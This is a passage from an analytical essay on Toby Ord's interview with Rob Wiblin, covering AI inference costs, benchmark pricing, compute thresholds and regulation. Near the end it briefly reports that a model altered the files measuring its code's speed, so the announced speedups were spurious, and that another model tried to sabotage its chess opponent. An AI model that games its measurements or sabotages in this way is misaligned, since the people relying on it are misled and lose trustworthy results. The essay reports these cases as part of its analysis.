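| 87.5% at $4,560 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5% at $11.64 | 12 | 390 times | 4 times |
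| 87.5% at $4,560 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98% at $0.52 | 14 | 8,800 times | 5 times |
| 75.7% at $27 | Gemini 3 Pro, 75% at $0.49 | 11 | 55 times | 3.5 times |

The fall to Gemini 3.1 Pro's price equals about 2,400-fold a year, or 1,900-fold with the January 2025 estimate of $3,400. Both rates exaggerate how much more efficient the models became. The expensive test cost 170 times as much as the cheaper one but gained only 12 points, because voting had almost stopped helping. A later model that could score slightly higher without the huge vote would save nearly all of that money at once. The comparison with the cheaper test avoids this problem, and it shows a 55-fold fall in cost in 11 months. That is still far faster than Ord's rate, though he had warned that his rate came from training.

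Some of the fall probably comes from training on puzzles like these. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, called the number 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. They concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, by accident or by design, and that this helped it by an amount they could not measure.

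Such training can greatly reduce cost. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that a tiny model trained on ARC-style puzzles scored 29.5% at $0.0007 per puzzle, about a thousandth of what o1 cost to score 31%. The results aren't strictly comparable, because the tiny model's puzzles were public and its cost covers only the hardware, but neither difference is likely to explain a thousandfold gap.

Practice on grid puzzles can't be the full explanation, however. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grids with unfamiliar interactive environments that a model has to explore. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. These results make it hard to believe that the companies were only teaching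 their models one kind of puzzle, though they don't show how much of the fall in ARC-AGI-1 costs came from practice.

Ord was therefore right that o3-preview's score did not show what a normal budget could buy in December 2024. He also warned that people who misread the jump from 32% to 88% as three months of progress would overestimate future progress. On this benchmark, their forecasts turned out to be more accurate than his.

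### Do the companies mean to mislead?

In the interview, Ord attributes misleading charts more to confusion than to deceit, a milder view than the one at the end of his January essay. Wiblin is more suspicious and says the companies sometimes try to "slip past" messages that would not survive scrutiny.

The o3 chart is weak evidence of concealment. ARC Prize drew it, although Wiblin calls it OpenAI's. The chart has dollars along the bottom and labels o3's results "tuned" to show that the model had been trained for the test. ARC Prize also published the number of attempts and tokens. Its first table gave no cost for the expensive test, but in a note that the software developer Simon Willison copied at the time, ARC Prize explained that OpenAI had not yet set a price and gave the factor of 172, from which anyone could estimate the cost.

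A better reason for suspicion is that OpenAI didn't publish results it could have. Ord presumes that it has its own version of the chart with both models tested at the same levels of compute. He also raises "truth in advertising", complaining that companies announce a preview model's scores and then say nothing when the product can't match them. OpenAI did confirm to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model with less compute, but customers who remembered the 88% would have had to read ARC Prize's website to find out.

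Researchers with no product to sell also leave out costs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that only 9 of the 80 papers it surveyed reported both cost and performance. That fits Ord's milder view that people in the field are more often careless about cost than dishonest. Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for the two o1 charts from September 2024, because whoever drew them needed the compute figures to place the dots but left the numbers off the axis.

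## Paying for every use: prices, access and regulation

A company pays once to train a model, but pays for inference every time someone uses it. In the interview, Toby Ord compares this to the difference between a stock and a flow. If the number of customers grows tenfold, each customer's share of the training bill falls by 90%, while the inference cost of each answer stays the same.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the essay behind this part of the interview, has a rough formula for the compute that a model uses over its lifetime. Without post-training and constant factors, it is

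*C* ≈ *N* × *D* + *d* × *N* × *I*

The first term is pre-training, with *N* weights and *D* tokens of text. The second is inference, with *d* answers of *I* tokens each. For a model like GPT-4, Ord assumes a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. Inference then overtakes pre-training after ten billion answers, a number he believes leading commercial models usually reach. But someone with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens before the total changed much.

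### From $1 an hour to $10,000

Ord supposes that AI would transform the world at the level of a "GPT-6", two steps beyond GPT-4, where each step is worth 100 times the pre-training compute. He says the model might cost a dollar an hour to run if companies got there through training, but would cost $10,000 an hour if they got there through inference scaling. By his rule, each tenfold increase in pre-training that a company replaces with inference makes every use ten times as expensive.

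Ord leaves out the maths, which takes two steps. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he estimates that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference, so a company that relies on inference pays about 1,000 times as much per answer. But the trained model also gets more expensive to run. The usual way to spend 100 times the training compute is to use ten times the weights and ten times the data, and every token the model writes has to pass through all those weights, so each answer costs ten times as much as before. The inference route therefore costs 1,000 ÷ 10, or 100 times as much per answer as the training route, which is a tenfold increase for each tenfold increase in training compute that it replaces.

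According to Forethought's paper, a tenfold increase in inference is worth between half and all of a tenfold increase in training. Ord suggests 0.7 as a rule of thumb for this exchange rate. If the rate is *r*, the extra cost per tenfold increase in training is 10^(1/*r* − 0.5).

| Exchange rate (*r*) | Extra cost per tenfold increase in training | What $1 an hour becomes after two GPT-sized steps |
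|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times | $1 million |
| 0.67 (the interview's rule) | 10 times | $10,000 |
| 0.7 (the paper's rule of thumb) | 8.5 times | $5,200 |
| 1 | 3.2 times | $100 |

The interview and the paper roughly agree, but the $10,000 figure comes from the middle of a very wide range. It also depends on the model being able to use a millionfold increase in inference. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later version of the paper for the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) notes that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. If they do, no amount of spending on inference would achieve the GPT-6 result with that model.

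### How much of the recent progress costs more to run

RL made reasoning models better at a given answer length and also taught them to use much longer answers. Only the gains from longer answers raise the price of every use. In October 2025 Ord tried to separate the two kinds of gain in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*.

Ord used Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, and assumed that an earlier Sonnet was its base model. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the base model's score fell below that line. That gap is the gain from RL at equal answer length, and he attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

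| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens and cost proportionally more. Two Epoch AI researchers had put the split at about half and half by comparing the base model with Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking switched off. But even then, Sonnet 3.7's answers were about twice as long as the base model's, and Ord's method corrects for this.

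The result comes from one pair of models from one company. It is also better evidence of who pays for the gains than of what caused them, because the base model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without RL. Ord accepts this, and says the more important question is whether the split changes from one generation of reasoning models to the next, which outsiders lack the data to answer.

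### What an AI agent costs per hour

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which Ord published in December 2025, examines the costs behind METR's time horizons. He calculated an hourly cost for each model by taking the longest tasks it can complete half the time and dividing the cost of running it on them by the hours a person would need. If horizons triple every year and the cost of these tasks triples too, AI stays equally competitive with people. If costs rise faster, Ord thinks METR's trend becomes more like Formula 1, showing what the best machines can do when cost doesn't matter.

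METR had published a chart of horizon against cost for several models. At their cheapest points, Grok 4 cost $0.40 per hour of equivalent human work and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near their limits, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour, GPT-5 cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks and o3 cost $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considers moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

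The evidence is weaker than "moderate" suggests. The sample is small, and the upward trend depends on OpenAI's models, whose prices METR had estimated from o1's. The method also tends to overstate costs near a model's limit. Ord takes the amount a model may spend on each task, as shown in the chart, and divides it by the model's horizon. But that budget also has to cover tasks much longer than the horizon, because the horizon depends partly on successes at those tasks.

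METR (2026) has since described a measure better suited to his question, the lowest spending at which a model reaches a fixed score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In one of its examples, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens to do the same, at about a third of the cost.

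At Epoch AI's rates, a $10,000-an-hour model would cost $10 an hour after three to four years. According to the reply, benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models. Still, the evidence so far, including an even faster fall in costs on ARC-AGI-1, suggests that inference scaling makes new abilities expensive for a few years rather than permanently.

### When an expensive answer is worth it

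High costs matter less if the answers are valuable enough. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a reader responding to Ord's essays brought up OpenAI's claim that its compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. Ord believed the figures but doubted that the growth in compute had caused the growth in revenue. He thought it more likely that revenue had determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

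In the interview, Ord offers a simpler test. Suppose a company introduces a version that costs ten times as much. If a fifth of its customers buy it, it brings in twice as much money as the old one. If fewer than a tenth do, it brings in less, and each further increase in inference contributes less money towards the next.

Mathematics is the best case for spending heavily on one answer, because a theorem has to be proved only once. A company therefore pays for the inference once, as it does for training. At Ord's $10,000 an hour, a million-dollar prize for a proof would cover 100 hours of work, including failed attempts, so a price too high for office work could still be worth paying for a proof.

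### If the compute goes into deployment

Ord expects inference scaling to make the arrival of human-level AI more gradual. When a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that there could be millions. If each copy needs 100 times the inference, the company can run only 1% as many. More customers then start using the model as its price falls, some at $5,000 an hour and others at $2,000. Wiblin finds this reassuring because a hostile model could not run enough copies of itself to stage a rebellion, and researchers could study it before it became cheap. Ord suggests that it might be worth paying even a million dollars an hour to demonstrate the model to the UN General Assembly for six hours.

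The same prices make access less equal. For a while, anyone with $20 a month could use the best AI in the world, which reminded Ord of Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke. That ended when OpenAI introduced a subscription at ten times the price. Ord worries most that a company or its government might keep the most expensive uses for itself, using perhaps a million times the normal amount of inference on work it considers important.

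He also expects room for more competitors. Software favours a few big companies because an extra copy costs almost nothing, but an industry in which every answer costs money is more like making hammers, where each extra hammer costs money to produce. Wiblin adds that much of the profit might then go to chipmakers.

Stolen or published weights would be worth less, because the new owner would still have to pay to run them. Ord calls this "bring your own compute". His GovAI report of October 2025 makes a weaker claim than the February paper, that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of weights. He adds that someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only a few good answers and can afford a lot of inference for each, so more models become dangerous in that person's hands.

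Governments face a similar problem with compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a Californian law uses 10^26. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could use 10,000 times the inference and perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. Counting inference towards the threshold would not solve this, because one task with a million times the usual inference takes as much compute as a million ordinary tasks, and a large company's normal usage could easily hide it. Companies can also spread inference over many data centres, so governments that watch only the largest ones will see less. Governments would also have less leverage, because companies would not need quick approval for a power plant beside one huge site as much.

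In February Ord called this "breaking" the strategy of thresholds, and in May he told Wiblin he didn't think anyone could overcome the problem. By October he was using the word "complicate" instead, and wrote that regulators need not abandon thresholds. The most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute, and they benefit from extra inference too. He also noted that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account, and suggested testing what models can do with a lot of inference compute. The October version is more convincing, because a threshold can still pick out most of the models that need testing, as long as the tests allow for heavy use.

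### Open weights and unreleased models

Open-weight models have not fallen further behind closed models since the interview. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap was nearly ten months in December 2024. Public benchmarks may understate the gap, since *How far behind are open models?* found that it was 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

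This counts against Ord's suggestion to Wiblin that free models might stop at about the level of GPT-4. It does not directly test his claim about their value, which depends on running costs. But Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes "incredible cost-reductions" once an open model can do a task, so many users seem to choose these models because they are cheap, which is nearly the opposite of what Ord expected.

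His October warning about misuse seems to have held up better. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000, before users had received the updates. That is a low price for a way into other people's computers, though it would be a high one for an ordinary answer.

Ord's concern about unreleased models is harder for outsiders to check. He told Wiblin that existing rules and voluntary commitments often apply to models that companies deploy, so a company could avoid many of them by keeping its strongest model in-house. When everyone used the same leading model, the public could assume that the company's staff had nothing much better, or that everyone else would get any better model within a few months. Ord therefore wants governments to ask companies what their best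 internal models can do.

### If the compute goes back into training

Many of these effects reverse if companies use inference to train better models, because then they pay for it only once. The simplest way is to have a reasoning model write thousands of proofs and programs, check them, and add the best to the training text for the next model. More ambitiously, a company could train a model to immediately give the answers it now reaches only after long thought, and then repeat the process.

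DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero. It started with a network that suggested moves in a Go position and estimated who would win. To amplify the network, DeepMind combined it with a search program that ran it thousands of times to explore possible continuations. The combination played much better than the network alone. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the results of the games, a step called distillation. The improved network then guided a new search, which produced even better games to learn from.

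Ord calculates that DeepMind must have repeated this loop about 1,160 times. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its rating was 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network still scored 3,055, about the level of a human professional, so using most of what the search had discovered now took almost no computation.

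Ord gives a literal version of this loop perhaps a 10% chance of working for language models, but he thinks something like it has a substantial chance. Companies already commonly train small models on the reasoning of large ones, which is one round of the loop. Repeating it is difficult without a clear measure of success. Every game of Go has a winner, but a model can't send 10,000 emails to a regulator to find out which is the most persuasive. The loop might therefore work for maths and programming but stall elsewhere. In his October report, Ord adds that nobody had yet seen a company succeed with it on language models, which "should give pause".

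If it did work, outsiders might notice very late. The training would count towards the EU's threshold, but the duties apply only once a company puts the model on the European market. A company could improve its models a great deal in private, then release one that was both far more capable and cheap to run. Expensive inference would have prevented such a sudden arrival.

Training of this kind also depends on rewards, so it brings back reward hacking. Ord told Wiblin about a company that had used DeepSeek's R1 to speed up important pieces of machine-learning code and announced improvements of up to a hundredfold. Others checked and found the results spurious. Ord recalls that the model had in some cases altered the files that measured the speed. In another example, researchers set up a chess game to see whether a model would try to sabotage the opposing program, and it did. Ord finds cases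 like the first more troubling because the company had believed its results and published them. He isn't sure that such incidents will lead to regulation, because people may get used to them while the stakes are low.

### Ord's proposals

Ord thinks people who work on AI policy spend too much time on what the current minister might accept. His main suggestion is a moratorium on AI beyond human level. Biologists agreed not to clone humans or make inheritable changes to human genes because they were nowhere near knowing how to manage the consequences, though they did not declare that nobody ever should. Ord would like AI researchers to have the same conversation, perhaps through their professional association, and to make anyone who breaks the moratorium unwelcome in the field. He gives this a 5 to 10% chance of working, which he thinks is high enough to be worth trying.

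He also wants any company that finds its newest model is deceiving people to be able to switch every customer back to the previous one, and to practise doing so, as in a fire drill. He proposes sunset clauses to opponents of regulation who fear that a bad rule will last forever. Under such a clause, a law expires after, say, two years unless legislators renew it.

He is less definite about how AI should fit into society and describes four possibilities. Companies could keep owning AI systems and renting out their labour. AI systems could become legal persons who own property and look for work, which might protect them from mistreatment but let them outcompete people. A limited number of vetted workers could use AI to design medicines and other products, much as nuclear engineers supply electricity to people who never handle uranium. Or everyone could receive the same advanced assistant, as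 a kind of universal basic income.

Wiblin worries that campaigners for a moratorium might waste their time and look naive. He also lists practical objections. AI is already far above human level at some things and below it at others, and a model that stays under the limit in training might exceed it with more inference. China might ignore the rule, and a ban could block uses that almost everyone wants. He and Ord reply that speed limits are also arbitrary and some drivers break them, yet nobody concludes that roads should have none.

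Ord's answer about China is weaker. He argues that racing is in neither country's interest, so neither has a reason to cheat and cooperation should be fairly easy. But this holds only if both governments believe they would lose control of what they built. A government that expected to keep control would have a strong reason to cheat, so any agreement would need a way to check compliance. When he spoke to Wiblin again in July 2026, Ord mentioned a Cold War solution, in which each side sawed up weapons in the open where the other's spy planes could see.

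In the 2025 interview, Wiblin also suggests a narrower rule. Many people think much of the danger would come from AI systems programming their successors with hardly any human scrutiny, so governments could set a limit before that point. Ord agrees that they could forbid companies to hand AI research over to AI. He thinks many companies would obey even if nobody checked, because most of their leaders and employees want to follow the law. Wiblin expects the companies to ask exactly what the rule covers, which would at least start a negotiation about what is too risky.
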